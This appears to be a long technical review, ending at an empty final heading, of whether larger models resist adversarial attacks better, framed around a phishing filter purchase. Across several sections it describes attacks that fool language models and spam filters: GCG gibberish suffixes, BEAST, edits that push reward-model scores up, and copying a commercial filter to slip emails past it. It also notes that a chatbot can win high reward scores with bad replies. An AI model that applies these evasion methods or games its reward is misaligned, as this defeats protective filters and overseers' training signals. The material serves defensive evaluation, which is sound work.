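Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about how the inputs are distributed and required only that they lie within distance 1 of the centre. The minimum Lipschitz constant is then of order √(*n*/*p*), without the factor *d*. For some datasets, 60,000 parameters might therefore be enough to fit 60,000 noisy examples smoothly.

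Wu and colleagues point out that researchers had robustly fitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with about a million parameters, and ImageNet with 10 to 100 million. The ImageNet figure conflicts with Bubeck and Sellke's estimate. This may be partly because they define robustness differently, but it also shows how much the estimate depends on an effective dimension that nobody knows well.

Their other result is that any model that fits below the noise level, however large, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order *n*^(1/*d*). For 60,000 examples, this is about 1.2 in 50 dimensions, 3 in 10 dimensions and 9 in 5 dimensions. As more examples fill a limited space, they get closer together, and an exact fit must be steep between close neighbours with different noisy labels. The constants in this proof are also poor, reducing the guaranteed minimum in five dimensions from 9 to less than 0.01.

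Wu and colleagues suggest that a team with too much data for its dimension might use fewer examples or add input coordinates to spread them out. This advice is risky because discarding data could make the model less accurate. They also proved that for some tasks, no smooth model can predict well unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. It makes more sense to keep the data and avoid fitting the noise.

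### From smooth fits to attacks on new inputs

The laws so far connect smoothness with fitting the training data, but a buyer wants to know how the model will handle attacks on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called this connection a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made some progress on it with a simple inequality. If an attacker can move each input by a distance *ρ*, then

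training error under attack ≤ (√(ordinary training error) + *Lρ*)²

because the attack changes each prediction by at most *Lρ*. On new data, the error under attack is at least *σ*², since no model can predict the noise.

Suppose the noise variance is 0.04, the ordinary training error is 0.01, *L* is 1 and the attacker can move inputs by 0.05. The training error under attack is then at most 0.0225, but the error on new data is at least 0.04. A team that tested attacks only on training examples would underestimate the model's error on new data by at least about 44%. If *L* were 2, both bounds would be 0.04, and the inequality would no longer prove a gap.

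More and colleagues then derived new minimum values for the Lipschitz constant. For all smooth functions together, the minimum stayed at order *n*^(1/*d*). For only those functions with a small error under attack, it depended on the size of the attack. Wu and colleagues' limit still applies to these functions, so the second result doesn't show that they are smoother than that limit allows. Neither result directly includes the number of parameters, so they don't show that a larger model resists attacks on new inputs better.

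### Capacity and examples in a prompt

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. They analysed a simplified one-layer model that solves regression tasks. The attacker shifts the kinds of task the model meets by a distance *ρ*, and the worst-case error is at most

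ordinary error + *C*₁*ρ*√(*d*/*m*) + *C*₂*ρ*²/√*N*

plus a small remainder. Here *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *m* is the size of the attention heads, the parts of the model that compare the examples. For a fixed acceptable increase in error, the tolerable shift grows as √*m*, so the model tolerates twice the shift with heads four times as large.

A proof assistant checked the key derivations, but the factor √(*d*/*m*) comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity scales with *m*. The paper's formula for that sensitivity doesn't contain *m*. The paper also shows that the fully trained model makes the same predictions as linear regression with a squared penalty, whose strength doesn't depend on *m* either. Two such models with heads of different sizes would then make the same predictions and be equally robust.

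The title therefore makes a stronger claim than the theory supports. In the paper's test of 21 real language models, those with greater capacity were generally more robust, but a model with 3 billion parameters tolerated slightly more wrong labels in its prompt than one with 7 billion. Changing the task or the examples in a prompt is also a different kind of attack from slightly altering one input.

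### Why exact fits can be easy to attack

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) gives the clearest theoretical case against fitting training data too closely. It covers the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which a network is so wide that its parameters barely move during training. Each prediction is then close to a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

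They measured adversarial risk, the expected squared difference between the true value and the model's prediction after an attacker has moved the input by up to *r* in the most damaging way. If the true relation has a smoothness of *s*, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, and *s* is at least 1, then the best risk that any method can guarantee is of order

*r*² + *n*^(−2*s*/(2*s* + *d*))

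The first term is the error caused by the attack, which remains even with unlimited data. The second is the error from having only *n* examples. With four dimensions, a smoothness of 3 and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 0.004. For an attack of size 0.1, the first term is 0.01, so collecting more data would help only a little. These figures leave out constants.

Hou and colleagues proved that a very wide network reaches this best possible rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits every label, the adversarial risk is at least of order ln(*nrᵈ*), which grows without limit as the number of examples *n* rises with *r* fixed.

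The quantity *nrᵈ* is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. An exact fit reproduces the noise in all their labels, so the attacker can move a new input to the one with the largest label error. Among 10 normally distributed errors, the largest is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and among 1,000 it is about 3.2. This reasoning applies to any model that fits every label, so adding parameters doesn't help as long as the fit stays exact.

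A model can perform well on ordinary data and still be vulnerable to attack. Hou and colleagues also analysed a model whose predictions have a narrow spike at each training example. With 10,000 examples in four dimensions, the spikes are about 0.001 wide and the examples are about 0.1 apart. A new input rarely falls on a spike, so the ordinary error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. This is an example of benign overfitting. But the adversarial risk grows without limit, because an attacker can aim for the spikes.

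The theorems leave out a wide range of training times. In the same example, the right stopping time is about 100 units, and the result about overfitting applies only after 10 billion. Hou and colleagues ran experiments that suggest what happens in between, using artificial data with one and five dimensions and a real diabetes dataset with ten inputs. In all three cases, the adversarial risk fell and then rose as training continued. It rose drastically in the one-dimensional case but levelled off in the other two. Averaging predictions over randomly shifted inputs, a common defence, worked well only in one dimension.

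The proofs cover regression with extremely wide networks and a fixed number of dimensions, so they don't directly apply to a fine-tuned language model. Results for high dimensions are mostly for linear regression. Hou and colleagues cite work by Donhauser and colleagues in which exact fits were vulnerable even when the labels had no noise. Correcting every wrong label may therefore not make an exact fit safe.

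### Attacks that leave the true answer unchanged

Researchers disagree about model size partly because they count different things as a successful attack. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer without changing the score that determines the true answer. Rewriting a phishing email until it is harmless is not a consistent attack, because the filter should then let it through.

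Suppose the true label is the sign of *x*₁, but a linear model uses the sign of *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. For the input (0.2, 0.2), the model's score is 0.3. The shortest change that brings the score to zero has length 0.27, but it makes *x*₁ negative, so the true label changes too. If a consistent attack may change only *x*₂, it needs a length of 0.6. A standard test with a limit of 0.3 would count this input as vulnerable, although no consistent attack exists within that limit.

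Even a model as simple as a linear one can be highly vulnerable to consistent attacks. Consider a linear model whose weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. If the inputs are normally distributed with a typical length of 1 and the true labels contain no noise, the model gets about 4.5% of inputs wrong. By Vilucchio and colleagues' formula, an attacker who can move an input by 0.1 can change the model's answer with a consistent attack on about 8% of inputs in 50 dimensions, 31% in 784 dimensions and 84% in 10,000 dimensions. This vulnerability comes from small errors in many weights.

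The effect of overparameterisation depends on how error is measured and on the setting. Vilucchio and colleagues found that more parameters can improve robustness overall but make the model more vulnerable on some inputs. Trends that hold over a moderate range of sizes can reverse when the model becomes extremely overparameterised.

Two of their measures can rank the same models differently, as robust accuracy and the attack success rate can. Suppose a larger model raises clean accuracy from 80% to 90% and accuracy under consistent attack from 50% to 54%. Its total error under attack falls from 50% to 46%, but the share of inputs that the attack turns into errors rises from 30% to 36%. Whether the larger model is more robust depends on which measure the buyer cares about.

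### Adding parameters or fitting less noise

The law of robustness and the results on early stopping are compatible because they answer different questions. The law gives a minimum size for a model that fits noise smoothly. A model that stops before it fits noise doesn't need to meet that minimum, as Bubeck and Sellke themselves point out. The distance between training examples matters too:

| | Examples far apart | Several examples within the attacker's reach |
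|---|---|---|
| Model fits the noise | A smooth fit can require about *nd* parameters, and having them doesn't guarantee one | An exact fit is vulnerable at any size |
| Model stops before fitting the noise | The law sets no minimum size | Very wide networks can reach the best possible rate |

With 60,000 examples, 50 dimensions and an attack of size 0.5, *nrᵈ* is less than one in a billion, so the attacker has practically no training examples within reach. Hou and colleagues' argument doesn't apply in that case, but the law of robustness may. With 10,000 examples, four dimensions and an attack of size 0.2, *nrᵈ* is 16, so their argument applies and a larger model can't make an exact fit safe.

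The phishing company should first check whether a candidate has fitted noise. If 1% of the emails have random wrong labels, D's training error of 0.1% shows that it has learned most of those labels, and C's error of 0.9% shows that it has learned at least a few. B's error of 1.6% doesn't prove that it has learned any, so the law gives no reason to replace B with a larger model.

Under the law, a model needs about *d* parameters per example, so the company can compare the effective dimension of its emails with the number of parameters per email. C has 350 parameters per email and D has 20,000. Nobody knows the effective dimension of the emails, but D probably has enough parameters unless that dimension is above 20,000. C might have too few. Based on the law, the company therefore has little reason to expect E to be more robust than D.

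The company has a better reason to try correcting the labels, regularising D more strongly or stopping its training earlier. These changes cost much less than moving to E, and they address the noise directly. They still need to be tested against attacks, because replacing words in an email makes discrete changes, while these theorems are mostly about small, continuous changes to numbers.

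## What experiments say about model size and adversarial vulnerability

The theorems about smooth fits leave out constants and assume idealised data, so the phishing company can't use them to predict whether E would be harder to fool than B. Researchers have also attacked models of many sizes, with results that seem to conflict. The simplest of five networks for medical images resisted attacks best, but among 36 general-purpose vision models, the larger ones did better. In language models, size helped on some tasks but not others. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers trained the models, how hard they attacked them and how they measured robustness.

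### Large networks in adversarial training

The belief that robustness requires a large model comes largely from Madry and colleagues. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law of robustness with the Madry group's results on handwritten digits. In 2018, the group also reported that making an adversarially trained network ten times as wide raised both its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network's width is the number of units or filters in each layer.

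They explained this by the shape of the decision boundary. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the right side of the boundary, while a robust one also has to put every slightly altered version of the image there. If images are points and their altered versions fill small squares around them, a straight line might separate two groups of points but cut through some of the squares, so the robust classifier needs a line with more bends.

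That is a good reason to use a large network for adversarial training, but not to expect one to be robust without it, because ordinary training doesn't push the network to learn the more complicated boundary.

### Five networks on medical images

The best experimental support for choosing a simple model comes from *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness for medical images* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used 5,863 chest X-rays, about 17,800 photographs of skin lesions, and 84,495 retinal scans. The X-rays had two classes, pneumonia and normal, the skin photographs also had two, and the retinal scans had four. The researchers tested five networks, which were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers and a plain network with five convolutional layers. They trained each network ten times on different random splits of the data.

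All five networks did about equally well on unaltered images. The researchers then attacked them with full knowledge of their parameters, using PGD and a faster one-step method. On all three datasets, the less complex networks kept more of their accuracy. The five-layer network did best, with 88.4% accuracy under PGD on the X-rays, 92.6% on the skin photographs and 78.4% on the retinal scans. These figures come from the attack strengths at which the best and worst networks differed most, so the gap between networks was typically smaller.

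The winning network has the fewest layers of the five, and Rodriguez and colleagues call it the least complex, but it may not be small. Its filters cover 7 × 7 pixels and their number doubles at every layer, so it has about 8.5 million weights. The eight-layer ResNet probably has far fewer. The experiment is therefore better evidence for shallow networks than for networks with few weights.

The researchers offer two explanations. Maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed that the five-layer network relied mainly on the diseased region, while the 50-layer network also used areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers also projected each network's internal representation of the images onto a plane. In this projection, the images lay closer to the 50-layer network's decision boundary than to the five-layer network's. The projection is weak evidence because, as the researchers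 acknowledge, it loses information.

Adversarial training, which the researchers applied only to the four ResNets, changed the ranking. Under strong attacks, it raised accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on the X-rays, 73 on the skin photographs and 46 on the retinal scans, but it also lowered clean accuracy. The eight-layer network was still the most robust on the first two datasets. On the retinal scans, the largest dataset and the one with the most classes, the 50-layer network was the most robust and had the highest clean accuracy.

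Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that medical teams without the expertise or resources to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately. This is sensible advice for similar image tasks, but they attacked only about 150 images per class. Teams that are able to use adversarial training should do so, because it helped models of every size.

### Correct answers and stable answers

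A model's prediction counts toward robust accuracy only if it is correct before the attack and the attack fails to change it. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured these two conditions separately. They are a different group from the Wu, Huang and Zhang of the previous section. Clean accuracy measures the first condition. For the second, they introduced perturbation stability, the share of inputs whose predicted label no allowed attack can change, whether or not that label is right. If 80 of 100 images are correct, 70 are stable and 55 are both, the robust accuracy is 55%.

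They trained networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 to minimise

loss on unaltered images + *λ* × extra loss that an attack can cause

where a higher *λ* puts more weight on stability. The table shows results for TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities. The first three rows use the same *λ*, and the last three use the best *λ* for each width. The attack success rates follow from the clean and robust accuracies.

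| Width | *λ* | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 31.4% |

With *λ* fixed at 6, stability fell as the networks got wider, and the widest network was no more robust than the middle one. When each width used its best *λ*, the widest network was the most robust. Researchers had often saved time by tuning *λ* on a small network and reusing it on a large one, which made large networks look worse than they could be.

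Wu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that wider networks are more vulnerable. They base it on falling stability, but stability also counts wrong answers that stay the same. At *λ* = 6, the narrowest network gave stable wrong answers on 21.5% of the images and stable right answers on 47.8%. For the widest network, these shares were 13.1% and 54.2%. The widest network was less stable because it made fewer stable mistakes, and its attack success rate was slightly lower than the narrowest network's.

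With the original form of adversarial training, wider networks were easier to attack. At *λ* = 1, the attack success rate was 37.9% for the narrowest network and 41.5% for the widest. Doubling *λ* for the widest network reduced its rate to 34.7% and barely changed its clean accuracy, so the extra vulnerability came from the training setting, not width alone.

They also proved that, in very wide networks, an upper limit on how sharply the loss can change near an input grows with the square root of the width. This is consistent with the law of robustness, which sets a lower limit that falls as models grow. An upper limit alone can't show that the loss changes more sharply in wider networks, but their estimates of this sharpness during training were generally higher for wider networks.

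Tuning *λ* on a wide network takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues suggest tuning it on a thin network, recording the ratio between the two parts of the loss, and then automatically adjusting *λ* to keep that ratio while the wide network trains. For the widest network, this took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for trying six values of *λ*, and reached robust accuracy within 0.1 points of that search.

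### Smaller models trained for longer

A team with a fixed training budget has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how to do this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images that resembled the originals, and fitted the formula

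loss = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grow. The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the best plan is to increase both at about the same rate. In one version of their fit, a budget 100 times as large is best spent on a model about 9 times as large and about 11 times as much data.

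By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large. Its robust accuracy was 70.7% under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more data, and it reached 71.6%. They also calculated that a model half the optimal size needs about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. The extra training is often worthwhile because the smaller model needs less computation each time someone uses it.

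Size still helped when the training data grew too. The study's best network, which was larger than any used to fit the formula, was trained on 500 million images and reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. So the finding that a smaller model beat a larger one is about the best use of a compute budget, and doesn't mean that size itself made the larger model vulnerable.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as models grow. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Leaving these out raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Part of the remaining vulnerability on this benchmark therefore comes from invalid images, so Vilucchio and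 colleagues' distinction between consistent and other attacks matters in practice. The exact share is uncertain, though, because the only human judges were three people from one research team.

Even 90% is far out of reach by scaling alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. They expect more progress from better training algorithms and architectures.

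### Thirty-six vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models with about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They averaged the attack success rate over six kinds of altered image and fitted the line

attack success rate (%) = 141.2 − 13.4 × log₁₀(parameters)

so a model ten times as large had a success rate 13.4 percentage points lower. For a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters, the line gives 42%, and for the largest DINOv2 model, with 1.14 billion, it gives 20%.

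The larger models had usually also trained on more images, with a correlation of 0.59 between model size and dataset size. To separate the effects, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. The small effect for data does not establish that data hardly matter, because the datasets, which ranged from 1.2 million labelled photographs to 22 billion images, differed in quality as well as quantity.

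Individual models also fell far from the line. Attacks on the largest DINOv2 model succeeded 10.3% of the time, about half the rate the line predicts, which the team attributes to the model's carefully selected training images. Attacks on a Swin V2 model with 198 million parameters succeeded 16.8% of the time, where the line predicts 30%. That difference is as large as the predicted effect of making a model ten times bigger. The fairest comparison is among the four sizes of DINOv2, which were all trained on the same 142 million images. The larger models in that family were more robust.

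The bigger limitation is that none of the six kinds of alteration used a model's gradients to search for its weak spots. The alterations were random changes of colour and contrast, two sets of geometric patterns laid over the image, manipulated objects, ordinary damage such as blur and noise, and artistic versions of the same subject. Most of these test brittleness rather than resistance to an attacker, and in the CLIP experiments on simplicity bias the two didn't go together. Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks would be needed to see whether the trend holds.

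Targeted training could make up for a large difference in model size. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even when the geometric pattern was faint. After fine-tuning on images with such patterns, it came close to human performance on them. A standard-size DINOv2 model, with more than three times as many parameters, also came close. But fine-tuning didn't protect the networks against patterns in new colours.

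### Predicting robustness from effective dimensionality

If parameter count is a poor guide, a better measure of complexity might predict robustness. *Complexity Matters* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2024) tested effective dimensionality, the measure preferred by Wilson, which roughly counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine. Khachaturov and Mullins calculated it for several families of image networks and attacked each network with PGD, AutoAttack and random noise. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so a network that fell from 80% to 40% scored 0.5.

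Networks with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust, and in most families the larger networks had lower effective dimensionality. A claim such as "complex models are easier to attack" can therefore be true of a set of networks when complexity means effective dimensionality but false when it means size.

Adversarial training also fitted the pattern. In three networks, a strong version reduced effective dimensionality by 19 to 24%, or by 29 to 31% with extra training data. Across training methods, relative accuracy under attack was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each drop of 10 in effective dimensionality. The fit was close, but Khachaturov and Mullins calculated it after removing outliers, mainly poorly trained models.

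Effective dimensionality is not yet reliable enough for choosing a model. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets didn't follow the trend, and the researchers lacked the resources to test larger networks. A correlation also doesn't show that lowering effective dimensionality would make a network robust. Calculating effective dimensionality requires information about the curvature of the loss, and a team with that much access to a model could test its robustness directly by attacking it.

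In their experiments, larger networks tended to be more robust than smaller ones of the same type, sometimes only marginally, but size was a poor predictor of which of two different types was more robust. The phishing company therefore can't infer from parameter counts whether boosted trees are easier to attack than a language model.

### Language models with ordinary training

The most relevant experiment for the company is by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned ten sizes of Pythia, an older family of open language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of the newer Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. One task was to separate spam from legitimate email. They trained on 20,000 examples, as many as the company has.

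The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The result is usually gibberish, such as a string of unrelated words after an email. Another attack, BEAST, builds a suffix of 25 tokens without using gradients, and a third tries random tokens.

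The effect of size depended on the task. The table gives the lowest accuracy among repeated training runs for the smallest and largest Pythia models, together with the effect of size on GCG's success rate:

| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | Attack success rate as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | No steady trend; higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
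| Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | Falls from nearly 100% to under 20% |
| Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two chatbot replies was less harmful, but not on spam. The differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because even the small Qwen2.5 models had trained on a huge amount of text, much of it generated by larger models.

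Larger models always took more computation to attack, because every attempt requires running the model. Fooling E with GCG would take about 30 times as much computation per round as fooling D. This protects the company only if the attacker has to pay for the computation, which isn't the case when the attacker tests emails by sending them to the company's own filter.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful requests, and found that larger models were consistently more robust. They think this is because the chatbots had already gone through safety training, since larger models learned more from each attacked example.

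### Language models with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round, they generated 200 new attacked texts aimed at the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the medical image experiments.

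Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation overall, because each round required so much more. If the phishing company had few attacked emails to learn from, that would favour E. If computation is the main limit, D is the better choice, since E would have to reach the same robustness in about a thirtieth as many rounds as D to use no more computation. Models of all sizes improved at a similar rate, so those that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it.

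A defence also has to work against attacks that weren't part of the training. The results here were mixed:

- Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, at every size.
- Training against random tokens helped small models more than large ones against GCG. For small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%.
- When GCG's tokens appeared near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
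- When the tokens came at the start, no size was reliably protected.

The third result is the study's best evidence that size helps, because real attackers don't limit themselves to the place a developer expects. But the last result shows that a small change may be enough for an attacker to get around the training, even with a model of 11.6 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. At every model size tested, doubling the training increased the computation the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. This trend favours attackers, but it doesn't compare the two sides' total computation. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker must repeat the computation for every email, so a defence can still be worthwhile.

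The balance moved towards the defender as models got larger. If that continued, large enough models would eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, and it assumes that attackers don't find a more efficient method.

### Reward models of three sizes

Newer results also don't show a steady benefit from size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies so that training can favour the better ones. An attacker, or the chatbot itself during training, may produce a bad reply that gets a high score.

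Researchers compared three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as they knew, none had gone through adversarial training. In one group of attacks, a search program kept editing a bad reply until it outscored the good one. In the simplest attack, which required no search, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good reply and counted any increase in the score as a success. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, but the inserted sentences worked more often as the models grew.

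Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the inserted sentences count as successful even if they raise the score only slightly. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that a bigger and better-trained language model is automatically more robust.

Adversarial training made a larger difference. Tamber and colleagues trained their own reward model with 3 billion parameters, using a combination of four methods. The success rate of simple edits, such as swapped letters and deleted words, fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, and the success rate of inserted sentences fell from 2.33% to 0.03%. But an attack that replaced words with others that fit the context still worked 97% of the time, down from 99.3%, although it needed more edits. The model's average accuracy at picking the better reply fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

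Protection against one kind of attack often didn't carry over to another. In models that rank search results, training against simple edits cut their success rate from 94.2% to 75.6% but made the models slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Training against inserted text almost eliminated that vulnerability but didn't protect against edits. Similarly, if the company trains its phishing filter to resist changed words, an added paragraph of harmless text may still fool it easily.

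### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy equal across sizes | Robustness as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues, medical images | No | Yes | Falls |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, medical images | Yes | On one dataset of three | Best in the smallest network on two datasets and in the largest on one |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | Rises if *λ* is tuned for each width |
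| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | Rises if the data grow too |
| Zimmerli and colleagues, 36 vision models | No | No | Rises, without gradient-based attacks |
| Khachaturov and Mullins, image networks | No | No | Tends to rise within a family |
| Howe and colleagues, spam | No | Nearly | No steady trend |
| Howe and colleagues, film reviews | No | No | Rises in both families |
| Tamber and colleagues, reward models | No | No | Highest in the middle size on most attacks |

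Adversarial training explains a good part of the disagreement. Without it, robustness rose, fell or did neither as models grew, but with it, larger models usually did at least as well as smaller ones, given suitable settings and enough data. This fits Madry and colleagues' explanation, since the capacity for a more complicated boundary helps only if the model is trained in a way that requires one. The main exceptions are the two medical datasets on which the eight-layer network stayed ahead.

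Clean accuracy matters almost as much, because any input a model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with *λ* = 6, the widest network's robust accuracy was 6.4 points higher than the narrowest one's. Its better clean accuracy would have given it a 5.4-point advantage even if attacks had succeeded at the same rate against both networks, so most of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in ordinary accuracy. After tuning, the gain in robust accuracy was 8.4 points, and about 2.9 of them came from a lower attack success rate.

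The difficulty of the task is related to whether larger models are more robust. On easy tasks, such as spam detection, even the smallest model gets nearly everything right, so a larger one can't be much more accurate. On film reviews, larger models were both more accurate and harder to fool. But difficulty isn't a complete explanation, because larger models were much better at comparing the lengths of words but no more robust on that task.

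Model size relative to the amount of training data also varies between studies. Rodriguez and colleagues trained a 50-layer network from scratch on a few thousand X-rays, while Bartoldson and colleagues had up to 500 million images, so it isn't surprising that extra layers were more useful in the second study. For pre-trained language models, the amount of fine-tuning data is a weaker guide to whether a model is large for its data. Tuning the training settings can also reverse the robustness ranking of different model sizes, so a study that uses the same settings for every size may be testing whether those settings suit large models.

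Differences between model sizes show up only when the attack is neither so weak that every model looks robust nor so strong that every model fails. Howe and colleagues therefore used ten rounds of GCG on some tasks and two on others, so their success rates can't be compared across tasks. Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training looked much more beneficial with a small attack budget than with a larger one. A small budget could also exaggerate the benefit of model size if a larger model only delays the attacker.

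The phishing company's situation is closest to the spam experiments and the first test on medical images. Its candidate models have had no adversarial training, the task is fairly easy, and the error rates of B, C, D and E on new emails are within half a percentage point of each other. Neither study gives the company a reason to pay for E for better protection. They don't show that B is safer than D either, because the medical study compared only image networks and the spam study compared only language models. If D is too easy to fool, the evidence favours training D adversarially over switching to E, provided the training covers inserted text as well as changed words.

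## Testing the remaining candidates under attack

Four of the phishing company's candidates have an error rate below 3% on held-out emails. The company now has to find out which of them also keep the attack success rate to 20% or less. It will test B, C and D first, and E only if D fails. E made slightly more errors than D and costs about 30 times as much to run, and the experiments on model size gave little reason to expect it to be harder to fool.

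If an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been badly chosen, badly programmed or too short. A comparison is therefore fair only if the attacks are about equally good against every candidate.

### What the attacker can change and know

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarises the standard advice from a 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. The company should do this before testing. Its attacker wants to get a phishing email past the filter and may change up to five words, as long as the email still works as phishing. Howe and colleagues checked by hand that the correct labels hadn't changed in a random sample of attacked texts, and the company can do the same with a hundred emails.

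The National Cyber Security Centre describes the attacker's knowledge on a scale from open box, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, to closed box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the decisions. Most phishers are near the closed end, but keeping a model secret can fail. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an attack on a spam filter made by Proofpoint. The attackers used data that the filter left in emails to build a copy of it, then used the copy to work out how to get past the real filter. The phishing company therefore applies its 20% limit to open-box attacks and reports closed-box results separately.

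### The same budget for every candidate

An attack budget limits how much computation an attack can use as well as how much it can change the input. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attacks on nine image networks and counted every calculation of a model's output or gradient, so that no attack could score higher just by running longer. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from any of the attacks.

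The same attack can score very differently in different software libraries. APGD, for example, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts. A team using the second library would have greatly overestimated its model's robustness. A sensible precaution is to run the software first on a model that others have already broken and check whether it gets similar results.

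The company allows 1,000 queries per email against each candidate. An equal limit on computation would allow far more attempts against B than against D. Queries are the better unit here because the attacker doesn't pay for the computation.

The report also has to give the candidates' error rates on unaltered emails unless those rates are similar. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as standard practice to report clean and robust accuracy side by side. The error rates of B, C and D are within half a percentage point of each other, so their attack success rates are easy to compare. The report should also define attack success rate, because Cinà and colleagues divide by all inputs, whereas Howe and colleagues divide only by those the model first got right.

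### Several attacks, including adapted ones

*Auto-ART* (2026) cites a comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Models could improve on average over the attacks and still do worse than random guessing in the worst case. The company therefore counts an email as a failure if any of its attacks gets the email through. If one attack fools C on 30% of emails and another on 20%, the combined failure rate is between 30% and 50%.

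At least one attack should be designed for the model it targets. In a 2025 study cited in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences for language models. The defences' original tests had found attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the company added a spelling corrector in front of D, for example, it would have to attack the corrector and D together.

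### Masked gradients

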